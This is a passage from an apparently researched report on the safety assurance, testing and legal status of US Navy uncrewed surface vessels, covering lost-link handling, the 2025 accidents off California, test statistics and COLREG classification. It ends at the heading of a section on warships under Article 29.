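Ships can lose contact often and for long periods, according to *A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems* (2023), which reports attack tests on the AI of uncrewed boats. Onboard software can take over during these gaps, but it first has to detect that the link is lost, commonly with a watchdog timer. The control station sends the ship a short message at regular intervals, and each message restarts the timer. If the timer runs out, the ship treats the link as lost.

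The time limit on a lost link should depend on whether a person or the software is steering. A ship under remote control at 25 knots covers almost 400 metres in 30 seconds, and nobody can correct its course while the link is down, so it needs a limit of a few seconds. Under supervised autonomy the software is already steering, and a longer limit avoids a fallback at every brief interruption. During emission control the control ship may also stop transmitting. The software then needs the planned length of the silence, or it will treat the silence as a failure.

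IMO's code says that a ship should be able to notify its remote operators when it enters a fallback state. If the link has failed, the notice cannot reach them, and they have to rely on already knowing what the ship is planned to do. This is a good reason to keep fallback behaviour simple and predictable.

A link controlled by an intruder can be worse than no link. If a control centre's security fails, the code calls for a separate mechanism to shut off the centre's communications and control. The ship should then enter a fallback state, or another control location should take over, until the centre is secure again.

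A ship also needs rules for leaving a fallback state. For fully automated road vehicles, an EU regulation requires self-checks or a human operator to confirm that the cause of the fallback has gone, but *Automated vehicles* (2026) finds the rest of the procedure largely unspecified. At sea, a link that repeatedly drops and returns could make a ship keep stopping and starting, which other crews would find hard to predict. The software could wait until the link has been steady for several minutes before resuming normal operation. It should also discard commands that arrive late, because a turn that was safe ten minutes ago may now point the ship at another vessel.

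### Failures that arrive together

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) describes a hypothetical collision in which two ordinary failures combine. A remote operator is about to steer a crewless cargo ship clear of another vessel when the link drops. The ship detects the loss and switches to autonomous operation as designed, but rain and salt have impaired its cameras. The other vessel's crew expect the ship to follow the COLREGs, but it does not, and several of them die in the collision.

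The operator can compensate for dirty cameras while the link works, and clean cameras can replace the operator when it fails. Bad weather can disable both the link and the cameras, so multiplying their failure rates can understate how often they fail together. Suppose storms take up 2 per cent of a ship's time at sea, and that in a storm the link is down half the time and the cameras are useless half the time. Each is then unavailable for 1 per cent of the time at sea. If the failures were independent, they would coincide for 0.01 per cent of that time. Even if they are independent within a storm, they coincide for 0.5 per cent, which is 50 times as much.

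Under IMO's code, designers should consider foreseeable events that affect several systems at once, as well as single failures. For a USV, this means checking the sensors continuously while the link is working, so that a supervisor can slow the ship or change its route before the software has to navigate on its own.

After an engine or steering failure, a ship can neither return nor reliably hold position. A rudder needs water flowing past it, so a ship that loses its engine soon loses most of its steering too. If the rudder jams with the engine running, the ship circles until the engine stops. In either case, it can anchor in shallow water, signal that it is not under command, and wait for a tow. The Navy's 30-day engine tests address how likely such a breakdown is, but not what the ship does after one.

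Spare equipment, or redundancy, helps most when parts fail at random. A second engine can replace a broken one, but two computers running the same program on the same data will make the same mistake. The backup for contact avoidance should therefore use different sensors or a simpler program. Redundant sensors also have limits. If two speed readings disagree, the software can detect an error but can't identify which reading is wrong without more information, which a third reading can usually provide.

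### Which controller is in command

An uncrewed boat often has at least two computers that can affect its movement. The boat's controller operates the engine and rudder, while the autonomy software sends the controller courses and speeds. The two can come from different suppliers. The U.S. Navy and its partners are developing both government and industry autonomy software for small USVs such as the GARC, whose hull comes from BlackSea Technologies.

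Problems arise if the autonomy software and the boat's controller register different modes for the boat. If the software sends commands that the controller does not accept, the boat may sit idle. The opposite error is worse, because the boat can move while the people around it believe it is switched off.

A watchdog timer catches only some of these faults. If the autonomy software freezes, it stops resetting the timer, and the boat's controller can put the engine in neutral. Software that is running normally but in the wrong mode keeps resetting the timer, so the watchdog does not detect the fault.

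IMO's code therefore also requires the navigation system to coordinate with the ship's other systems to prevent conflicting commands. Only one location may have control at a time, and both the control centre and the ship must clearly show which one it is. The means of overriding the navigation system must be simple, act immediately and be independent of that system.

On a small boat, a separate radio receiver wired directly to the engine cut-off can meet the last requirement, because it would still work if the autonomy computer froze. Designers have to decide what happens when this stop channel loses its signal. If the engine cuts out, the boat is safer in a harbour, but an enemy can stop it at sea by jamming. If the engine keeps running, jamming will prevent anyone from stopping the boat. A naval boat could reasonably be set to cut out in port and keep running on operations, provided that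 nobody can change the setting by accident.

### The June 2025 capsizing

On 23 June 2025 an uncrewed boat capsized the support boat that was towing it out of Channel Islands Harbor, California. According to a preliminary investigation by Naval Information Warfare Systems Command (NAVWAR), quoted in DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, the uncrewed boat received "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on" and accelerated past the support boat, overturning it. Rescuers recovered the support boat's operator, who declined medical attention. NAVWAR halted the activity for a safety stand-down and added safety procedures. It did not answer DefenseScoop's question about whether a person or a technical malfunction had sent the command, and would not confirm that the uncrewed boat was a GARC.

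The journalist Katrina Manson gives a much fuller account in her book *Project Maven*, excerpted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026). Manson identifies the boat as a GARC running software from the defence contractor L3Harris. The plan was to tow the boat with its engine in neutral and autonomy off until it was well out to sea. According to Manson, a safety investigation found that an operator on the dock had mistakenly sent a message that disabled the lock meant to keep the boat out of autonomy mode. L3Harris said the operator did not work for the company.

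Manson writes that once the boat was in autonomy mode, it had to keep 80 metres away from all other objects. The towline was presumably shorter than that, so the boat could not have met the requirement however it moved. It sped up, slowed down and swung from side to side in front of the towboat until the towboat capsized. It then turned back towards the captain in the water, for reasons that remain unclear. Another captain steered a boat between them, and a third towboat picked the man up. The episode took about three minutes.

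If Manson's account is right, the contact avoidance software caused the danger by following its distance rule in a situation it was not designed for. In the terms of IMO's code, the boat was in an unsafe state, outside its envelope and not in any fallback state. The software could have been designed to cut the engine when a towline pulled hard on the boat, or when an object stayed close whatever the boat did.

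The towboat captain, who was closest to the boat and in the most danger, also had no way to take control of it, although a person on the dock could unlock it by remote message. After the accident, according to Manson, the boats gained a physical button to block such accidental commands and a prominent display of their operating mode. Both changes address the accident's cause, but Manson does not mention any new way for a towboat captain to stop a boat that is already moving.

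### The July 2025 collision

A second accident off California followed within weeks. A Reuters investigation, reprinted by Dawn as *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), reported that one drone boat stalled during a Navy test in July. While officials tried to fix a software fault, another drone boat hit the stalled boat's starboard side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water.

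Reuters obtained videos of the collision and confirmed them using two sources, the landscape and the boat's markings. From the footage, The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) identifies the drifting boat as probably a Saronic Corsair and the second as probably a GARC. The second boat approached at high speed, struck a wave just before the impact and appeared to continue on course afterwards. None of these reports mentions an injury.

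The collision is well documented, but its cause is not. The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment. One unnamed person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. This broadly fits the official statement on the June accident and Manson's account of it, but there is no published official finding on the July accident.

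It is also unclear whether the moving boat was steering itself, whether its contact avoidance was switched on, or whether its software had detected the stalled boat. Each answer would point to a different fault, but in every case the stalled boat depended on others to avoid it while fast boats were still running in the exercise area. A test director who can stop every boat at once can protect a stalled one without first finding out why it stalled. In open water there is no test director, so a stopped USV needs lights and radio warnings that other vessels can recognise, and enough power to keep them on.

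After the July collision, the Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris worth close to $20 million, according to two unnamed Reuters sources. The unit declined to comment, and L3Harris would not discuss the contract but defended the safety of its software. The pause is weak evidence about who was at fault, because Reuters did not report that the collision caused it or which company's autonomy software the two boats were running.

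### Continuing the mission without a link

In its solicitation for the Modular Attack Surface Craft, quoted in TWZ's *Navy Unmasks Its Vision For Fleet Of Uncrewed Modular Surface Attack Craft*, the Navy asked for a vessel that can "safely continue the mission" after losing its link. In effect, the Navy wanted the operating envelope to include operation without a link, so that losing the link would only reduce the ship's capability.

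There are good military reasons for an uncrewed ship to continue after losing its link. An enemy will probably try to jam the link, and a fleet that stops or goes home when jammed is easy to defeat. On the open ocean, continuing is often also safer than drifting. But a ship can continue safely only if it can do all the watchkeeping itself, even if the enemy also jams satellite positioning. It must also monitor its own sensors and machinery, and recognise when it should no longer continue.

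The length of the outage matters a great deal. Suppose that a supervisor has to correct the software once every 500 hours on average, at random times. The chance that the ship will need at least one correction during an outage of *t* hours is

P = 1 − e^(−*t*/500).

The chance of at least one missed correction is 0.2 per cent in a one-hour outage and about 13 per cent in a three-day outage. Not every missed correction would end in a collision, but software that performs well under supervision could still be unfit for a long outage.

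The quoted requirement sets no maximum length for the outage and does not distinguish between waters. A supplier could meet it with a short demonstration in empty ocean, which would reveal little about how the ship would behave at night in the Singapore Strait. A stricter requirement would specify, for each part of the route, how long the ship may continue without contact, which faults end that permission, and where the ship should then wait. A ship that approaches a crowded strait with its link already down should normally wait outside it.

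## Evidence that an autonomous ship is safe

Before a navy lets a ship keep sailing without a communications link, it needs evidence that the ship will avoid other vessels on its own. Tests provide part of that evidence, and engineers have separate, easily confused terms for the rest.

Reliability is the probability that a system does what its specification requires for a stated time, while safety is freedom from unacceptable harm. A system can have one without the other. The boat that capsized a towboat in June 2025 may have followed its 80-metre distance rule reliably, with dangerous results. A ship whose engine often fails may still be fairly safe if it sails only in an empty bay.

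Testing means running the system and recording what happens. Certification is an authority's formal decision that the system meets a stated standard, and the next section covers who makes that decision for a warship. Assurance is broader and means giving people good reason to trust the system, using tests, analysis and design records. Even passing every test may provide little assurance if nobody has shown that the test conditions resemble those the ship will meet at sea.

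### An assurance case for one claim

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For example, a small assurance case could support the claim that a USV keeps clear of small craft in coastal traffic by day. This example is invented, but most of the doubts in it come from the trials described in earlier sections.

Nobody can test the claim that an autonomous ship keeps clear of small craft until it has an operating envelope, the set of conditions in which the claim applies. For example, the designers might limit the ship to 12 knots in daylight, with at least three nautical miles of visibility, waves below 1.25 metres, the radar on and no more than six contacts within a mile. They might define small craft as boats between 3 and 20 metres long, and keeping clear as staying at least 100 metres away.

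These limits determine how well each part of the ship has to work. If the ship is moving at 12 knots and a motorboat comes straight at it at 25 knots, the gap closes at 37 knots, or 19 metres per second. If the ship needs 90 seconds to confirm the contact, choose a turn and move clear, it has to detect the boat about 1,700 metres away, so the designers might require detection at one nautical mile. At that distance, a 3-metre boat would be about three pixels wide on the camera used in the NavEYE trial.

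The hazard is that the ship and a small craft come within 100 metres of each other. Each way this could happen needs a sub-claim that rules it out.

| Sub-claim | Evidence that would support it | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The ship detects every small craft within one nautical mile | Radar and camera recordings from the same coast, with test boats that log their own positions | Detection programs are much weaker on small vessels, as the WUTDet tests showed |
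| It predicts their movements well enough | Comparison of its tracks with the test boats' logs | Jet skis and dinghies turn more sharply than the ferry in the NavEYE trial |
| It chooses a manoeuvre that keeps 100 metres clear | Simulated encounters, with a proof for the simpler ones | Several boats at once may leave no manoeuvre that satisfies every rule |
| It completes the manoeuvre in time | Turning and stopping trials, both loaded and empty | Wind, current and growth on the hull slow the response |
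| It detects that it is leaving the envelope, and enters a fallback state | Trials in which testers cover a camera or add contacts | Haze can thicken gradually, and a boat can still hit a stopped ship |

If the five rows cover every cause of failure, the chance that the whole claim fails is at most the sum of the chances for each row. If the designers accept one failure in 10,000 encounters and divide it equally among the rows, each row may fail once in 50,000 encounters. Splitting the claim saves some work, because testers can check detection on recorded data without sailing the ship again for each new version. But recordings cannot show how the crew of a real boat reacts when the ship turns.

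A well-known weakness of assurance cases is that the developer usually writes them, and people who want to finish a project look harder for support than for objections. An independent reviewer should therefore try to find flaws in the argument, starting with hazards that the table omits. One such hazard is a swimmer beside an anchored yacht, since the envelope mentions only boats.

### Looking for unsafe commands

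Traditional hazard analysis often starts by listing a ship's components, working out how each can fail and tracing the consequences. This works well for faults such as a seized pump, but the boat in the June 2025 accident may have had no broken parts.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, focuses on how a system is controlled. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, such as injuries aboard another boat, and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram showing who and what can command the ship and what information each receives in return. For a USV, the diagram would include the planner, the autopilot, the remote operator and the people who install software updates.

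For each command in the diagram, the analysts ask when giving it, or failing to give it, would be unsafe. They then look for possible causes, such as a broken part or wrong information, and write a constraint to prevent each one. The table applies these questions to one command from the planner, "turn to starboard", in cases where every component works as designed.

| How the command can be unsafe | Example | Possible cause |
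|---|---|---|
| The planner does not give it when the ship needs it | The ship holds its course while a boat closes from starboard | The tracker underestimates the boat's speed and predicts a safe pass |
| The planner gives it when it creates a hazard | The ship turns into the path of an overtaking vessel | The planner considers only the crossing vessel |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The ship turns just as the other boat swerves the same way | The planner waits for a more certain classification |
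| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The ship resumes its course before the boat is clear | The tracker loses the boat in the sun's glare and deletes it |

The same questions apply to the command that switches autonomy on. That command is unsafe while a boat is under tow, and an analyst who recognized this would require a lock that nobody can release remotely while the towline is attached. The hazard is easy to see after the June 2025 accident. A team might have thought of it beforehand, depending on whom it invited, and a towboat captain would probably have raised it.

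STPA also takes a lot of work. Ten commands, each with four ways of being unsafe in eight operating contexts, give 320 combinations to consider, and a real ship has more. The method produces no probabilities, so it can show that a wrong speed estimate might cause a collision, but not how often.

### What failure-free hours can show

Time at sea is the most direct evidence of how often failures happen. Suppose they occur at a constant rate λ per hour. The chance of a clean run of *T* hours is then

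P(no failures) = e^(−λ*T*).

The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which the chance of a clean run would be only 5 per cent. Setting e^(−λ*T*) = 0.05 gives λ = ln 20/*T*, or about 3/*T*.

For 720 hours, the length of the engine run that Congress wrote into law, the bound is 3/720. A ship that navigated that long without a failure would have shown only that it fails less often than about once in 240 hours. The true rate could be far lower, but the run is too short to show it. Supporting a rate of one in 100,000 hours would take about 300,000 hours without a failure, or 34 years of continuous sailing. A single failure in that time would raise the bound to about 4.7/*T* and the requirement to about 474,000 hours.

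A target of one failure per 100,000 hours is not too strict. If the 30 vessels that the Navy ordered in September 2026 each spend half their time at sea, together they will log about 131,000 hours a year. At the target rate, they would average more than one failure a year, which many people would consider too many if "failure" means hitting another vessel.

The vessels may not last long enough for their own operating records to show that they are safe. Rebecca Gassler told an April 2026 hearing that the Navy assumed a life of five years for each (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels*, 2026). Ten ships from one builder, at sea half the time, would log 219,000 hours in five years. Even with no failures, that would be too few hours to show a rate of one failure in 100,000 hours.

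Hours are also a poor measure of exposure to traffic. A ship that meets one vessel a day in mid-ocean has about 30 encounters in 720 hours. With no failures in 30 encounters, the true failure rate could still be almost one in ten. A ship in a busy strait might have 30 encounters in one afternoon, and they would be harder. A safety record should therefore list the number and type of encounters as well as the hours.

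Close passes are more common than collisions, so testers can estimate their frequency sooner and use it to compare two versions of the software on the same route. But nobody yet knows how many close passes by a particular planner correspond to one collision, and the ratio for human crews may be quite different.

### Simulation, search and proof

A simulator can produce encounters far faster than sea trials can. If each encounter lasts ten minutes, a hundred computers, each running ten times faster than real time, would simulate 300,000 encounters in 50 hours. If the ship completed all of them without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate would be one in 100,000 encounters like those in the simulator.

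Real encounters differ from simulated ones in ways that matter. Let *m* be the share of real encounters that the simulator misrepresents. Then

P(real failure) ≤ P(simulated failure) + *m*.

If one real encounter in 1,000 involves something the simulator lacks, such as a large sail that hides a second boat, the total could be as high as about one in 1,000, no matter how many simulations the developer runs. Only comparing the simulator with data from the sea can reduce *m*. According to GAO's *Navy Shipbuilding* (2026), an audit of how the Navy tests its ships, the US Defense Department requires testers to validate a simulation and quantify its uncertainty before using it in operational testing, and live tests provide the data for this.

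Most random encounters are easy, so developers learn nothing from most of a random sample. Automated search looks for the hard ones. If six features describe an encounter, such as the other vessel's speed, its bearing and the moment it turns, and each has 20 possible values, there are 64 million possible encounters. Simulating them all would take one computer about two years at one second each. A search program instead simulates a few hundred, keeps those in which the vessels pass closest, alters them slightly and repeats. It may find a collision after a few thousand runs.

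The 2025 study of falsification-driven reinforcement learning uses encounters of this kind for training. This is a sensible way to improve a planner, but the developer then needs new encounters for the safety evidence, preferably from a different search method, so that the test does not repeat problems the planner was trained on. A search also cannot give a failure rate, because it deliberately picks unusual cases. If it finds no failures, the planner may be good or the search may have missed them. Some of the encounters it finds will also be irrelevant because they are unrealistic, such as one in which a trawler accelerates to 40 knots.

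Formal verification can cover every case at once, within its assumptions. Krasowski and Althoff's planner provably follows their coded rules for ordinary encounters if it knows the other vessel's position and motion perfectly. An assurance case that uses this proof must also show how often that assumption holds at sea. The planner's collision results are weaker evidence than the proof. It had no collisions in 600 artificial encounters, which gives an upper bound of one in 200 on the collision rate. For the 49 encounters from recorded traffic, the bound is about one in 17.

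A proof also depends on how the programmer translated the rules into code. The two programs that use different angles for a head-on meeting could both pass a formal check against their own definitions and still steer differently in the same encounter. Mathematicians cannot settle which definition is right, so experienced watch officers should review the coded rules before anyone verifies software against them. A monitor on the ship can also raise an alarm when the assumptions behind the proof stop holding.

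### From the test bench to the sea

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect the ship's real computers and controllers to a simulated sea, so the software runs at its real speed, with real delays and messages. This is a good way to find conflicts between the autonomy software and the boat's controller, which one of Reuters' sources blamed for the 2025 accidents off California. Testers can cut the link, freeze a computer or send a command in the wrong mode without endangering a towboat. But the sensor data are artificial, so engineers learn little about how salt on a lens or a swaying radar mast would affect the sensors.

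Sea trials can then add risk in steps. A ship might first detect test boats while stationary, then while moving, then avoid them with a crew ready to take over, and only later sail with nobody aboard and a chase boat nearby. Testers cannot safely stage the most dangerous encounters, such as a motorboat crossing the bow at the last moment, with members of the public. They use professional drivers or remotely controlled targets instead, and these behave more predictably than the public does.

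The *Overlord Program Phase I Demonstration Plan* required a "passive" mode, in which the autonomy software receives the sensor data and plans its manoeuvres while a person steers the ship. Testers can then see what the software would have done. A navy could run the same mode on its crewed ships. Fifty of them at sea half the time would produce 219,000 hours of test data a year.

Those hours would be excellent evidence about detection and tracking, but weaker evidence about avoidance. Once the officer turns the ship, the other vessel responds to that turn, so nobody learns how it would have responded to the software's choice. When the officer and the software disagree, somebody has to review the case or replay it in a simulator to find out which was wrong.

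### When the software changes

A software update can make old evidence irrelevant. Suppose one builder's ten ships receive a new version every month. If each ship is at sea half the time, together they log about 3,650 hours between updates. If only hours on the current version count, then even with no failures they can show only that the failure rate is below about one in 1,200 hours.

Discarding all the earlier hours after a software change is usually too strict. If a developer changes the colour of a warning on the operator's screen, and can show that this cannot affect steering, the evidence on collision avoidance still stands. If the tracker changes, everything that depends on its tracks must be reassessed. Developers can rerun a library of old encounters within hours to check for new mistakes. This catches known faults that have returned, but new faults may appear in encounters that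 are not in the library.

The effects of a change are harder to contain in a learned component. Engineers train an image detector by adjusting very many numbers together, so training it on new pictures of fishing boats may also change how well it detects kayaks. Suppose an old version misses 50 of 1,000 small boats in a test set and a new version misses 30. The new version might have found 35 boats that the old one missed and missed 15 that the old one found. If those 15 are all kayaks, the ship has become more dangerous to kayakers, even though its detector misses fewer boats overall. Testers therefore need results for each type of boat, with enough examples of each to detect a change.

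Evidence that a ship is safe can stop applying even if its code doesn't change. Gassler told the senators that interchangeable containers would let the Navy upgrade "at the speed of software". But a stack of containers may block a camera's view, and 25 metric tons of cargo can change how quickly a ship turns and stops. The Overlord plan also called for autonomy software that the government could move to another ship "with minimal effort". The new ship would have a different sensor height, turning circle and stopping distance, so even if the software were easy to move, much of its safety case might no longer apply.

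### The Overlord test plan

The plan is the most detailed public description of how the US government meant to grade autonomous navigation. The Washington Headquarters Services, a Pentagon administrative agency, drafted it as a solicitation for the Strategic Capabilities Office, which was working with the Navy's Unmanned Maritime Systems office. The plan's cover is undated, but the plan predates the first Overlord contracts, so it is probably from 2017 or 2018. It offered up to four teams a share of $90 million for a 12-month phase that would end in a competitive evaluation.

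Teams would give the ship a destination and let it complete each of eight test scenarios without further help. Unless a scenario required other conditions, the tests would take place in daylight, in clear weather and on a nearly calm sea.

| Vignette | Task | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect obstacles while stationary | False and missed detections, position error, range |
| 2 | Detect obstacles while moving and turning | The same, plus speed |
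| 3 | Cross more than 10 nautical miles of open ocean | Arrival within 40 minutes, human interventions, faults, false detections |
| 4 | Cover the same distance among up to three vessels | Arrival without touching an obstacle, interventions, faults, detection errors |
| 5 | The same, among up to six vessels | The same |
| 6 | Cover the distance in compliance with the COLREGs | The same, plus the number of violations |
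| 7 | Repeat 5 and 6 in rougher seas (sea states 3 and 4) | As before |
| 8 | Repeat 5 and 6 in rougher seas with fog or rain | As before |

The design's separate detection tests help show whether a failure came from the sensors or the planner. The teams had to hand over raw sensor data, planned paths and video from both the ship and the obstacle boats, so the government could check their conclusions. The government also had to approve each team's test plan.

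The definition of success is much weaker, because a ship that passed one metre from a fishing boat without touching it would succeed in vignettes 4 and 5. The plan defined high traffic density as a maximum of six vessels within a mile of the ship's projected track for the next three minutes. It set no minimum, so a lenient tester could call a nearly empty sea "high density". All the vessels were supposed to obey the COLREGs, so the tests did not cover crews who fail to give way. None of the eight vignettes specified darkness.

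The list of obstacles also had gaps. It included buoys 3 metres across, fishing nets, inflatable boats of up to 7 metres, sailing craft of up to 30 metres and fishing boats longer than 30 metres. A 12-metre motor fishing boat, common on many coasts, fitted none of these descriptions. The list did include a tug with a tow up to 914 metres behind it, which is a good test of whether software avoids passing between two contacts that only appear to be separate.

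The plan called for "multiple test runs" without giving a number. If a ship completed vignette 5 ten times out of ten, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26 per cent per run. Ten runs are therefore too few to show that a ship is safe, although they can expose a poor system. The government described the vignettes as samples and reserved the right to change them, so the tests it ran may have been harder.

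### Thirteen interventions in the Pacific

The plan made the frequency of human intervention an overall measure of performance, and there is one public count from a later exercise. In 2023 the Overlord ships Mariner and Ranger took part in Integrated Battle Problem 23.2, a Navy exercise in the Pacific. Safety personnel on board disabled the ships 13 times, according to Defense Daily's *Navy Unmanned Official Optimistic On USV Testing and Improvements To Fix Autonomy*, which quotes Captain Scot Searles, who manages the Navy's uncrewed maritime programmes. Searles was still optimistic about the tests and about improving the systems. His account implies that the interventions had more than one kind of cause, so it would be wrong to count all 13 as near-collisions or as errors by the avoidance software.

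The number of interventions also means little without the time the software spent in control. If, for illustration, that was 2,000 hours, the rate would be one intervention every 154 hours, with a 95 per cent range from about one every 90 hours to one every 290. For ships meant to sail for weeks without a crew, even one every 290 hours would be poor if each intervention prevented something serious, but much less worrying if most were precautions.

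To find out whether an intervention was needed, testers can replay it in a simulator from the recorded positions and see what would have happened if nobody had stepped in. They can then classify the outcome as a collision, a close pass, a broken rule, a machinery fault or no harm. Collisions matter most for safety, but a large number of harmless outcomes would suggest that the crew did not trust the ship or could not tell what it was about to do.

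Penalizing software for interventions can also discourage safety crews from intervening. Under the Overlord plan, each company was responsible for safety during its own tests, but interventions would count against its software. A company's safety crew therefore had a reason to wait longer before taking over. An independent crew, or a rule against penalizing precautionary stops, would give a more accurate count.

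### The 2026 demonstrations

The Navy used its newest test to choose who would build the 30 medium USVs. Seven companies took vessels to sea from June 2026. Naval Today's *US Navy plans 30 new medium unmanned surface vessels* (2026) reports that the tests covered how well each vessel perceived its surroundings, navigated by itself under the COLREGs and carried out a long mission. Three companies won orders. Leidos, PacMar Technologies and Sea Machines also completed the demonstration and will receive $15 million under its terms. Ceder reports that the seventh company, Birdon, finished too, although Naval Today does not list it among the finishers.

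Naval Today doesn't give scores, hours at sea, or the number of encounters or human interventions, so the pass rate is hard to interpret. If at least six of seven vessels completed the test, the industry may be as capable as the Navy believes, or the test may have been easy.

The length of the demonstrations limits how low a failure rate they could have proved. The Maritime Executive's *Prototype Warfare* (2026), an opinion article by Josh Richards, gives the Navy's range requirement as 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots. If the long mission covered that distance at that speed, it took 100 hours, and a run without failures would show that failures come less often than once in 33 hours. Even a vessel that sailed day and night from 1 June until the Navy announced the orders on 29 September would have logged only 2,880 hours, enough to support a rate of one failure in 960 hours. Only some of those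 hours would test contact avoidance, because much of a long voyage crosses empty sea.

The companies may have a great deal of other evidence. HII delivered two small boats for the Marine Corps in December 2025, and they went through government-led autonomy assessments and tests in degraded conditions. MarineLink's *Romulus USV Passes Critical Military Test* (2026) relays HII's announcement that the boats met the programme's technical objectives, again without figures. The boats are based on a 25-foot design, while the Romulus in the medium USV competition is 190 feet long. The results could support a claim that the software handles messages and missions correctly, but they are weak evidence that the larger ship can get out of the way, because the small boats turn and stop much faster.

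The demonstrations may not be over. The Navy announced that the first phase was complete, but Richards, writing on 29 November, expected the demonstrations to end in December. Richards also reports that a court directed the Navy in October to reconsider excluding Saildrone. On 23 September, six days before it announced the orders, the Navy had already invited proposals for a second phase of integration and testing.

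### How long to test before buying

The Navy's main argument for buying finished products is speed. Gassler told the senators that the cancelled MASC programme would have returned to prototyping for 12 to 18 months, and that the new marketplace should get production vessels to the fleet at least a year sooner. The request for proposals therefore sought "technically mature solutions", either conversions or new ships, according to Shephard Media's *US Navy to acquire and test uncrewed surface vessel prototypes*. In their written statement, Gassler and Trinque also cite years of testing with Sea Hunter and the Overlord ships.

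Rear Admiral Trinque cited the littoral combat ship, a crewed class, as a warning to the hearing. The Navy had combined two new types of ship, new mission systems and a new kind of modularity, and the programme "collapsed under its own weight". This time, he said, the containers would hold systems that already exist. That is a good argument for mature payloads, but it is less reassuring about the ships, some of which combine a new hull, new autonomy software and interchangeable cargo.

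GAO's audit supports some of the Navy's impatience. Operational testing, in which sailors use a ship in realistic conditions, often comes too late to influence what the Navy buys. More than half of the Columbia-class submarines should be under contract by the time the Navy expects to finish initial operational testing of the first one. Navy test officials told the auditors that traditional testing checked ships against specifications written years earlier, so a ship could pass without meeting the fleet's needs. Longer testing of that kind would not make a USV much safer.

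But GAO did not recommend testing less. It made three recommendations, based on shipbuilding programmes in general:

- The Navy should ensure that organisations representing the fleet consistently take part in planning tests. The Navy disagreed.
- It should decide how to maintain the capability of its ageing, remotely controlled test ship, which it uses to try out missile defences. The Navy partly agreed.
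- It should have a single plan for investing in digital test tools, which individual programmes now fund and develop separately. The Navy agreed.

The first and third apply readily to contact avoidance. Watch officers know which encounters frighten them, so they should help choose the tests. Testing all the ships in one simulator, on the same encounters, would let the Navy compare ten ships from one builder with ten from another. The companies should not be able to see the encounters in advance.

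The case for longer government testing is strongest for the avoidance software. A company can show that a hull is mature by sailing it, but the software may miss small boats too rarely for a summer of trials to reveal the problem, yet often enough to be unacceptable across a fleet. Testing on earlier prototypes does not fill this gap, because hours on Sea Hunter are evidence only about Sea Hunter's software. Gassler and Trinque write that the Navy can accept more risk with a medium USV than with a crewed frigate, but their reasoning covers only the Navy's own losses.

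Some advocates of early use do not assume that the products are mature. *Prototype Warfare in the Maritime Domain*, a paper from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, argues that the Royal Navy should field systems early and help refine them. Richards wants repeated trials alongside destroyers and supply ships to show how commanders can use a vessel when communications degrade. Rylan Hamilton, who runs the USV builder Blue Water Autonomy, told Defense One that the US Navy needs to see vessels "operating every single day with the fleet" (*Crowded field of robot-boat makers vies for Navy's attention*, 2026). Hamilton has ships to sell, but the statistics support the point, because only regular use can produce enough operating hours.

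The Navy can use autonomous ships early and still test them thoroughly if delivery does not automatically bring permission to sail anywhere. It could accept the first ships in 2027, confine them to quiet waters by day with an escort, and allow them into other conditions as evidence for each one comes in. A ship that had kept clear of small craft for a year off one coast would still have to be shown safe separately in fog, in darkness and in busy straits. Commanders would lose some flexibility, though they could still override the limits in wartime.

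Someone other than the seller or the buyer should judge when the evidence is good enough. For major programmes, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation does part of this job by approving test plans and reporting to Congress. GAO notes that in May 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered the director's office to drop any functions not required by law and to cut its civilian staff. The Navy is relying more on companies' demonstrations while the main independent reviewer has fewer people to check them.

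## Which rules bind an uncrewed warship and who certifies it

No international body certifies warships. Each navy decides whether the safety evidence for an uncrewed ship is good enough, but international law still applies when the ship sails among other vessels. Lawyers disagree about whether a USV is a "vessel" under the COLREGs, whether it is a "warship" under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), and whether software may keep its lookout. These are separate questions, since a USV could be a vessel without being a warship, or be both and still break the lookout rule.

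### Vessels under the COLREGs

The COLREGs apply to all vessels on the high seas and connected waters. Rule 3 defines a vessel as any water craft "used or capable of being used as a means of transportation on water", and mentions neither crew nor size. Warships get no general exemption. If a government decides that a ship of special construction cannot fully comply with the rules on lights, shapes and sound signals, Rule 1 lets it set the closest practicable alternative. This does not extend to the lookout or steering rules.

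A ship built to carry 40-foot containers easily fits this definition. The objections come mainly from UNCLOS. Global ECCO's *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems* explains that the United States has never ratified UNCLOS but largely treats it as customary law, at least for traditional uses of the ocean. RSIS (2024), a Singapore school of international studies, argues that a maritime drone is hard to call a ship because Article 94 requires ships to have crews. But Article 94 sets duties for the state whose flag a ship flies, including ensuring that the crew is appropriate in qualifications and numbers. A freighter with too few sailors is still a ship, even though it breaks that rule.

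*From technology to law*, an article in the Red Cross's law journal, finds that none of the definitions in the maritime conventions requires people aboard, and that scholars generally agree on this. But in an earlier article in the same journal, *International law and the military use of unmanned maritime systems*, Michael Schmitt and David Goddard thought it was not yet clear whether uncrewed craft were ships. Their article included underwater devices, for which the doubt is easier to understand.

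State practice mostly supports treating uncrewed surface craft as vessels. When China seized an American underwater glider in 2016, the US government called even that a "sovereign immune vessel". Australia's naval classification manual classifies remote and autonomous systems as naval vessels. Ukraine, by contrast, calls its Magura boats drones or weapons, and there is no public evidence that it has registered them as ships.

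A navy would also gain little by arguing that its USV is not a vessel, because other ships would then have no duty under the steering rules to give way to it, and their officers could not predict what it would do. It is close to settled that a medium or large USV in ordinary traffic is a vessel.

### Warships under Article 29

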